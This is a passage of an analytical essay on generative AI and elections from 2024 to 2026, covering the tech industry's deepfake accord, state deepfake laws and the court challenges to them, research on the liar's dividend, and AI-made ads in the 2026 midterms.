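By the time Schiller questioned the companies at Columbia, all three had signed a joint pledge. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) reports that eight major companies announced it at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February, and that another twelve, including X, joined them. The number of signatories later rose to 27. The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) lists eight steps for the companies to take "through 2024", including working on watermarks, trying to detect deceptive content, and being open about their policies. The signatories admitted that no combination of technical tools could fully remove the risk.

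The accord's definitions leave large gaps. The accord covers audio, video and images, but not text, which Lawson thought might make up the bulk of persuasion campaigns. Its steps on detecting and handling fakes apply to content meant for public distribution, not private messages. It would therefore not have covered the false text about the flooded school, which was both written and private.

CyberScoop reported three months after the signing that policymakers and researchers had not seen enough concrete action. The fullest review, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), drew on the progress companies reported in reply to a letter from Senator Mark Warner, on the accord's website and in a Brennan Center questionnaire. While 85 percent of the companies gave Warner some information, fewer than half used either of the other two channels. Across all three,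 companies addressed about two thirds of the commitments on average.

Six companies responded every time, among them Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and ElevenLabs, whose software had produced the fake Biden voice. Some answers were specific. Google, for example, reported contributing €25 million to a fact-checking fund. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" but didn't describe what they did. The Brennan Center took the answers at face value because the accord provided for no independent audit. Its review is therefore better evidence of how openly companies reported than of how well they protected people. Just Security criticized the accord's lack of concrete benchmarks and noted that its time frame had ended.

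### Platforms and federal agencies after 2024

Several arrangements that the checklists relied on weakened within a year. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its US program of independent fact-checkers with notes written by users. The following month the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA put staff who worked on election misinformation on leave and stopped funding a network through which local election offices shared warnings. These changes left county clerks who followed the Council's advice in 2026 with fewer people to contact.

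Two weeks before the 2026 midterms, senior Democrats accused social media companies and AI developers of "backsliding" on election security (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms*). The Democrats had a stake in the election, but a test published that week supports part of their complaint. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reran the Brennan Center's spring tests on six image generators and found real safety improvements at only one company.

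AI companies continued to look for abuse. In October 2026 OpenAI reported stopping Iranian operatives who had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories, under the names of seven invented reporters, in news outlets around the world. According to Ahmed, legitimate outlets had published some of this material. This is a problem for the advice to trust real news sites, which depends on how well those sites vet their contributors.

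### State deepfake laws

Legislators acted more forcefully than companies. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with election deepfake laws in June 2026, most of them enacted in 2024 or later. Laws in 28 states required disclosure, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibited certain deepfakes even if labeled, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle to keep up* (2026), an article by an AI policy scholar at the University of Denver.

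Louisiana's disclosure rule allows a campaign to run a fabricated video of a state candidate taking a bribe, as long as the video is labeled. The rule doesn't cover candidates for federal office. In Maryland, a label would not make the same video lawful, but a prosecutor has to prove that the person acted knowingly or recklessly, had a purpose such as influencing a vote, and caused or intended harm to a voter. Maryland also requires its top election administrator to issue corrections in response to credible reports of misinformation about voting, a step the Council could only recommend.

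Labels have a mixed record. The same article reports that in two experiments with 7,579 Americans, warnings on misleading AI-generated images made people less likely to believe the posts. Labels that said only that AI had made the content did little to change people's willingness to share it. Another study found that people rated headlines as less accurate when they carried an AI label, which the article treats as a sign that labels can raise doubts about accurate information. A disclosure law could therefore add to the distrust that Schiller feared.

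### The free-speech objection

Lies about politics are often legal in the United States, and courts are skeptical of laws that punish them. The clearest example is California's AB 2839, which covered digitally altered media that a reasonable person would think was authentic and that was likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election. It applied from 120 days before a vote until 60 days after, and almost anyone who received such content could sue. Satirists, including the website The Babylon Bee, challenged the law.

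In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled for the satirists and permanently blocked the law. California argued that it had exempted parody and was regulating only content that passed for a record of real events. But the law required creators of parody to attach a disclaimer, and it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not flattering ones. The state also did not have to show that a fake had harmed anyone, as it would in a fraud case. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but held that the law was not the least restrictive way to do so.

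Other rulings have been less uniform:

| State | What the court did | How far the ruling goes |
|---|---|---|
| California | Mendez also struck down AB 2655, which required platforms to remove candidate deepfakes that users reported | He relied on Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts; an appeal was under way in March 2026 |
| Hawaii | A federal judge held Act 191 unconstitutional in January 2026 | The law is permanently blocked |
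| Minnesota | An appeals court left the ban in force in February 2026 | The challenger had waited 16 months to seek an injunction |
| Montana | A federal judge blocked enforcement in September 2026 | The order protects one former legislator and one political committee |

The sources for these rulings are Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025), the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* page, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) and Lutey's *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (2026). Minnesota's success is little evidence that its ban is constitutional, because the appeals court based its decision on the delay. X also failed to get an early ruling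 against the ban because it had not shown that the law could harm it, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*.

Supporters of these laws reply that answering a lie, the usual remedy, takes time. The *Tracker* kept by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that backs such legislation, points out that someone could release a fake hours before a vote, too late for anyone to debunk it. The Slovak recording appeared during a pre-election silence period, so this is plausible. But the argument is a much stronger case for restrictions in the last days of a campaign than for California's six-month window.

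Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026) propose a narrower law in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*. In the period just before an election, it would punish people who knowingly lie about when, where or how to vote, or who impersonate a candidate, whatever tools they use. It would cover the false text about the flooded school without requiring proof that AI wrote it. They note that Mendez suggested in his ruling that rules about the mechanics of voting could be constitutional.

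This seems the most promising option for the local deceptions that worried Lawson, but it may not survive in court either. *Appeals Court gives Minnesota group leeway to discourage voting by nonincarcerated felons* (Cox, 2026) describes an August 2026 ruling that limited a separate Minnesota law against election disinformation. Any such law works mainly by deterrence, because prosecutors usually act after the vote.

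Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) counted 29 state deepfake laws still in effect in August. California and Hawaii had moved on to rules that aren't specific to elections. California now requires disclosure of AI-generated images, and Hawaii prohibits deepfakes in advertisements without the subject's consent. Congress had set no national standard for election deepfakes, though House Democrats planned to push a bill in 2027 if they regained power. Rijo's *Democrats win Congress* (2026) reported the day after the midterms that Democrats had won the Senate and were projected to take the House, upending Republican plans to override state AI laws.

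## What the elections of 2024 and later showed

A few weeks before the 2024 presidential election, Schiller spoke on an online panel called *Has the AI Election Threat Materialized?*, which NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics held with the Brennan Center. The other speakers included Adrian Fontes, Arizona's secretary of state, and Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center. The organizers leaned towards answering no, because they had seen no deluge of deepfakes and people had quickly spotted and debunked most of those that did appear. "Perhaps the warnings did their job," they wrote. Their write-up does not include Schiller's answer.

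Counting fakes is a reasonable way to check whether AI deceived many voters, though not whether voters had stopped believing real evidence.

### Deception in 2024

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. They judged whether somebody meant to deceive in each case and, if so, estimated what similar content would have cost without AI.

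They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Some of these were parodies, and in others a chatbot had answered an honest question wrongly. A California candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his voice to read typed messages to voters. The 39 deceptive cases included four financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 attempts to deceive people about politics.

Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor could have made something similar to each deceptive item for a few hundred dollars at most. One video in the database used a hired actor and no AI. Their estimate covers money but not time or convenience. The magician who cloned Biden's voice for the New Hampshire robocall said it took him 20 minutes and $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. Still, people who wanted to mislead voters mostly didn't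 use AI. Among the false claims it documented about the US election, the News Literacy Project found cheapfakes seven times as often as AI-made content. In Bangladesh, cheapfakes were more than 20 times as common as deepfakes.

The German Marshall Fund's list, which starts in September 2023, has 133 entries, still a small number for so many elections. But both that list and WIRED's include only cases that somebody noticed and reported, so they would miss a fake that stayed inside a family group chat. Kapoor and Narayanan also set aside the liar's dividend, which they called a real danger, to write about a different problem.

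The biggest false stories of the campaign's last weeks did not depend on AI either. Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI had not driven the false claims about pet-eating or federal hurricane relief. The political scientist Daniel Schiff did see an effect, though not on people's knowledge of events. He said that deepfakes had stirred up partisan animus and helped to cement misleading views of candidates. Deepfakes can have these effects even when everybody knows they are not real.

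### Why the effects were small

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay (2025) looked back at the same elections and argued that people had overestimated AI's influence from the start. One of their examples of alarm is a line from the Columbia summit that anybody who wasn't worried was not paying attention. They cite Aspen Digital as the source, but the speaker was Hillary Clinton, not Schiller.

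Simon and Altay point out that several things have to go right before AI-made falsehoods can swing a vote:

1. AI has to help people who make false material more than it helps people who make reliable material.
2. Voters have to see the false material, which competes with everything else on their screens.
3. Having seen it, they have to change their minds, and then their votes.

They consider reach the main bottleneck, because AI lowers the cost of producing a message but not of delivering it. They also cite evidence that persuasion is hard. A pooled analysis of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. In another experiment, researchers showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with only minimal effects. The people who consume the most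 misinformation tend to seek it out, and they can already find plenty that suits them.

Tailoring each message to its reader may not get around this, because in the experiments that Simon and Altay cite, GPT-4's tailored messages were not measurably more persuasive than its generic ones. Chatbot conversations are a more serious possibility, since they have changed people's opinions on several subjects, including conspiracy theories. But the researchers paid those participants to talk to the chatbot, and a campaign would have to find voters willing to do so without pay.

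This is good evidence that a flood of AI propaganda would not have turned many Harris voters into Trump voters, or the reverse. It is much weaker evidence about the local deceptions that Josh Lawson described. A voter can believe a false message that a polling place has moved without changing any political opinion. Few voters have strong beliefs about which school they vote in, and party loyalty gives them no reason to doubt the message.

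### Disbelief

The main experiments on the liar's dividend come from Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno. *The Liar's Dividend* (2024) reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real scandal involving a politician from text or video. Some then saw an invented response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. One version suggested that nobody can tell what is true any more, and another rallied supporters by blaming the politician's opponents. For comparison, other participants saw an apology or no response. The researchers measured how much support the politician kept.

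The excuse raised support for the politician across party lines when used against text, and did so more than an apology or silence. It had very little effect against video. The false claims also did not reduce participants' general trust in the media.

These results support part of what Schiller feared and count somewhat against the rest. Politicians can benefit from denying a true story, but their listeners didn't "stop believing anything they see". They gave one politician the benefit of the doubt and trusted the news about as much as before. However, a single survey cannot show what years of such denials would do.

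The result for video may also be out of date. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno collected their data in the early 2020s, when making a convincing fake video took skill and most people had never seen one. In 2026 anyone can make one by typing a request, so the excuse should work better against video now, though someone needs to rerun the experiment to test that prediction. Audio matters even more for scandals that begin with a secret recording, and a comparison of text with video doesn't show how well the excuse would work against audio.

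Some evidence suggests that people doubt too much in general. Simon and Altay cite an analysis that pooled studies of more than 194,000 people in 40 countries. Participants were good at telling false news from true, but when they erred, they more often rejected true stories than accepted false ones. This is the kind of mistake Schiller had in mind. The analysis does not show that AI caused it, and people had plenty of other reasons to distrust the news.

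In the most famous case of 2024, Donald Trump claimed in August that Kamala Harris had used AI to fake a picture of supporters greeting her plane in Detroit. The Atlantic Council (2024) noted that thousands of people had been there and that journalists had taken their own photographs. The side of the plane did not reflect the crowd because it was angled away, but the missing reflection became a popular argument that the picture was fake. Trump used the existence of fakes to attack genuine evidence of support for an opponent who had no scandal to escape, and he could do the same with any inconvenient picture.

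Trump did something similar in September 2025, when reporters asked him about a video of somebody throwing a bag out of a White House window. He said it was probably AI-generated, although his staff had already explained that it showed a contractor doing maintenance. He then plainly described the liar's dividend, saying that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

People can also mistake real footage for a deepfake without any encouragement. In May 2024, right-wing users shared a clip of the British MP Rachael Maskell telling a crowd that the country must "keep going" with migration. It looked like a deepfake because her lips didn't match her words and the BBC logo seemed to move. According to Verdict, the footage was real, but it came from a 2015 refugee rally and people were passing it off as new.

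By 2026, people had more reason to suspect that images of crowds were fake. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reported that Jasmine Crockett, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas, had used AI to enlarge the crowd in one of her ads. People who call a real crowd fake can now cite that ad as an example.

### Places where nobody was counting

Lawson's predictions about local races, private messages and speakers of other languages are the hardest to check. PolitiFact wrote that the Biden robocall stood out partly because nobody repeated it, but that is weak evidence about text messages sent to a couple of hundred people in one precinct.

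The local cases that came to light were fairly public. Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) describes how somebody posted an AI-generated image of false election results in Utah in 2025, before the polls had closed, and how Deirdre Henderson, the lieutenant governor, shared a warning about it on X. In New York's mayoral race, Andrew Cuomo posted and then deleted a deepfake ad that used racist stereotypes against Zohran Mamdani, who won. Utah has a state official who watches for such things, and New York has more reporters than any other American city, so neither case is much of a guide to a school board race in a county without a newspaper.

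*Generative Propaganda* (2025), which draws on interviews with people who fight online propaganda in Taiwan and people who make it in India, identifies communicating across languages as one of the things AI was useful for. But nobody outside an encrypted Spanish or Vietnamese group chat can count the falsehoods in it. In The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026), Laura Zommer, who runs the fact-checking organization Factchequeado, recommends that voters keep looking for visual clues but also make a habit of consulting trusted organizations, because they need not fully trust their own eyes.

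If a message giving a false polling place worked, there would be some evidence of it. Voters would go to the wrong building, and some would call the election office to complain. Turnout in the precinct might drop compared with its neighbors. Logging those calls the same way at every election would cost an office little and could let researchers compare them.

Some campaign methods may also become public only years later. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) notes that the public learned only after the 2016 election how heavily Trump's campaign had relied on digital advertising and on the data firm Cambridge Analytica. Simon and Altay are reasonably suspicious of stories about that firm's outsized influence, since learning that a campaign secretly used a technique does not show that it worked.

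### The 2026 midterms

In the 2026 midterms, American campaigns used generative AI openly and on a much larger scale than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had found about $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the whole 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). By early September 2026, it had identified at least 164 ads and $80 million in spending (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). In October its tally reached 220 ads and $137 million, which it called "almost certainly" too low. The total after the vote was $187 million, and 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

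The Wesleyan researchers' totals include any ad generated or enhanced with AI, not just deepfakes, and some of those ads would fool nobody. In one ad that Axios described, men in suits labeled "Crypto" and "AIPAC" toss golden basketballs at a carnival. But Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reported that more than 70% of the AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, and some of the fabrications were vicious. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11".

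The ad that got the most scrutiny targeted James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee made a video in which a lifelike, AI-generated Talarico recited social media posts and commented on them with lines such as "So true." The real Talarico had written the posts years earlier, according to The Express Tribune (2026). The video had a label in small letters in a corner identifying it as AI-generated, but Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert, told KEYT that he had missed it on first viewing. He said that seeing a candidate read the posts aloud "lands differently," and he considered the video deceptive even if the posts were real.

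This kind of ad is hard to fact-check. Calling the video fake is accurate but may lead viewers to conclude that Talarico never wrote the posts, while confirming the posts helps the ad. It also gives candidates a new version of the old excuse, since they can truthfully say "that video is AI" and leave people with a false impression of what they once wrote.

*How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) documented several more AI-generated ads, from a conservative nonprofit, that distorted Talarico's words and positions. Talarico still won, as did Democrats in many other races, and NPR concluded that the new ads had not swayed voters (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*).

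The conclusion is plausible and fits experimental findings on political advertising in general, but election results alone can't establish it, because nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the ads. James Blair, who ran Trump's midterm strategy, said that tactics had "little to no bearing on the results" because the election "was not close" (Sanders, 2026, *Trump's midterm strategist outlines what Republicans need to change*). Blair had an obvious interest in saying so, but a lopsided election is still a poor test of Lawson's fear about small changes in turnout, which would decide only close races.

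Chatbots handled common election falsehoods better than many people had feared. Norden, who had sat on the 2024 panel with Schiller, co-wrote the Brennan Center's August 2026 brief, *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?*, and discussed it with Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The researchers asked popular chatbots about false claims, including rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. According to Ahmed's summary of the findings, the chatbots consistently pushed back. This matters because people had begun to rely on chatbots. Xinhua cited a survey in which one voter in five planned to use AI to look into a race, and about twice as many had already received election details from an AI search summary.

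The chatbots' failure to recognize AI-made media bears more directly on Schiller's main concern. A voter who hears a damaging recording may well ask a chatbot whether it is genuine, which is the kind of question chatbots answer least reliably. Shortly before the vote, Walker (2026) reported in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts feared voters would start doubting what was real. Schiller had voiced the same fear three years earlier, and it was still mostly unmeasured.

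### Did preparation prevent the harm?

The organizers of the 2024 panel suggested that officials, companies and journalists had been ready, and that this was why so little went wrong. People who issue warnings can always make this argument, so it is only worth something if evidence could count against it. Some evidence could:

| What to look at | If preparation prevented harm | If the threat was weak anyway |
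|---|---|---|
| Attempts that companies and officials blocked | Many serious attempts | Few serious attempts |
| Places that prepared little | More harm than elsewhere | About the same |
| Later elections with weaker defenses | More harm than in 2024 | Still little harm |

OpenAI said that in the month before the 2024 election it refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates and President Biden. Many of those users probably wanted a joke or a birthday card, so someone outside the company would have to examine a sample of the requests before the figure could be used as evidence of attempts to deceive voters. Comparing counties to see whether preparation helps would also be difficult, because the best-prepared counties probably also have more money and better local news.

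The 2026 midterms come closest to a real test of whether preparation had protected voters from serious deception in 2024, because several of the defenses had weakened by then. Besides the cuts at the FBI and CISA and the end of Meta's US fact-checking program, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence shed more than 500 people, roughly 30% of its staff, between January and August 2025. It then announced further cuts and said it would scale back its center for tracking foreign influence campaigns, according to the Brennan Center. The tools for making fakes had also become far better. If preparation alone had protected voters, 2026 should have gone noticeably worse than 2024. There were many more fakes, but no sign that they decided the election. This counts against the strongest version of the argument, though only for fakes that the public could see.

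The more modest claim that the warnings discouraged deepfakes by making them embarrassing holds up better. The people interviewed for *Generative Propaganda* often made their use of AI obvious to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations, and the warnings may have had this effect if American campaigns felt the same in 2024. The embarrassment may have faded by 2026, when a national party committee put its name on a deepfake. Cheaper and better tools could also explain the change, and the two explanations are hard to separate because both happened at once. Even if the warnings reduced the number of fakes in 2024, they might not have prevented much harm, since the larger number in 2026 apparently did not change many votes.

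Preparing the public for deepfakes may also have done some harm. The organizers of the 2024 panel, at NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, credited news coverage with "priming Americans to be skeptical of what they see online." They saw this skepticism as a protection, but it is close to the general suspicion that Schiller called terrifying. A writer for The New Republic asked in 2024 whether the attention to AI was a larger threat than AI itself. Researchers could fairly easily test whether warnings cause general suspicion. They could show a typical deepfake warning to one group and no warning to another, then ask both groups to judge a mixture of real and fake recordings. A good warning would make people doubt the fakes more without making them doubt the real recordings.
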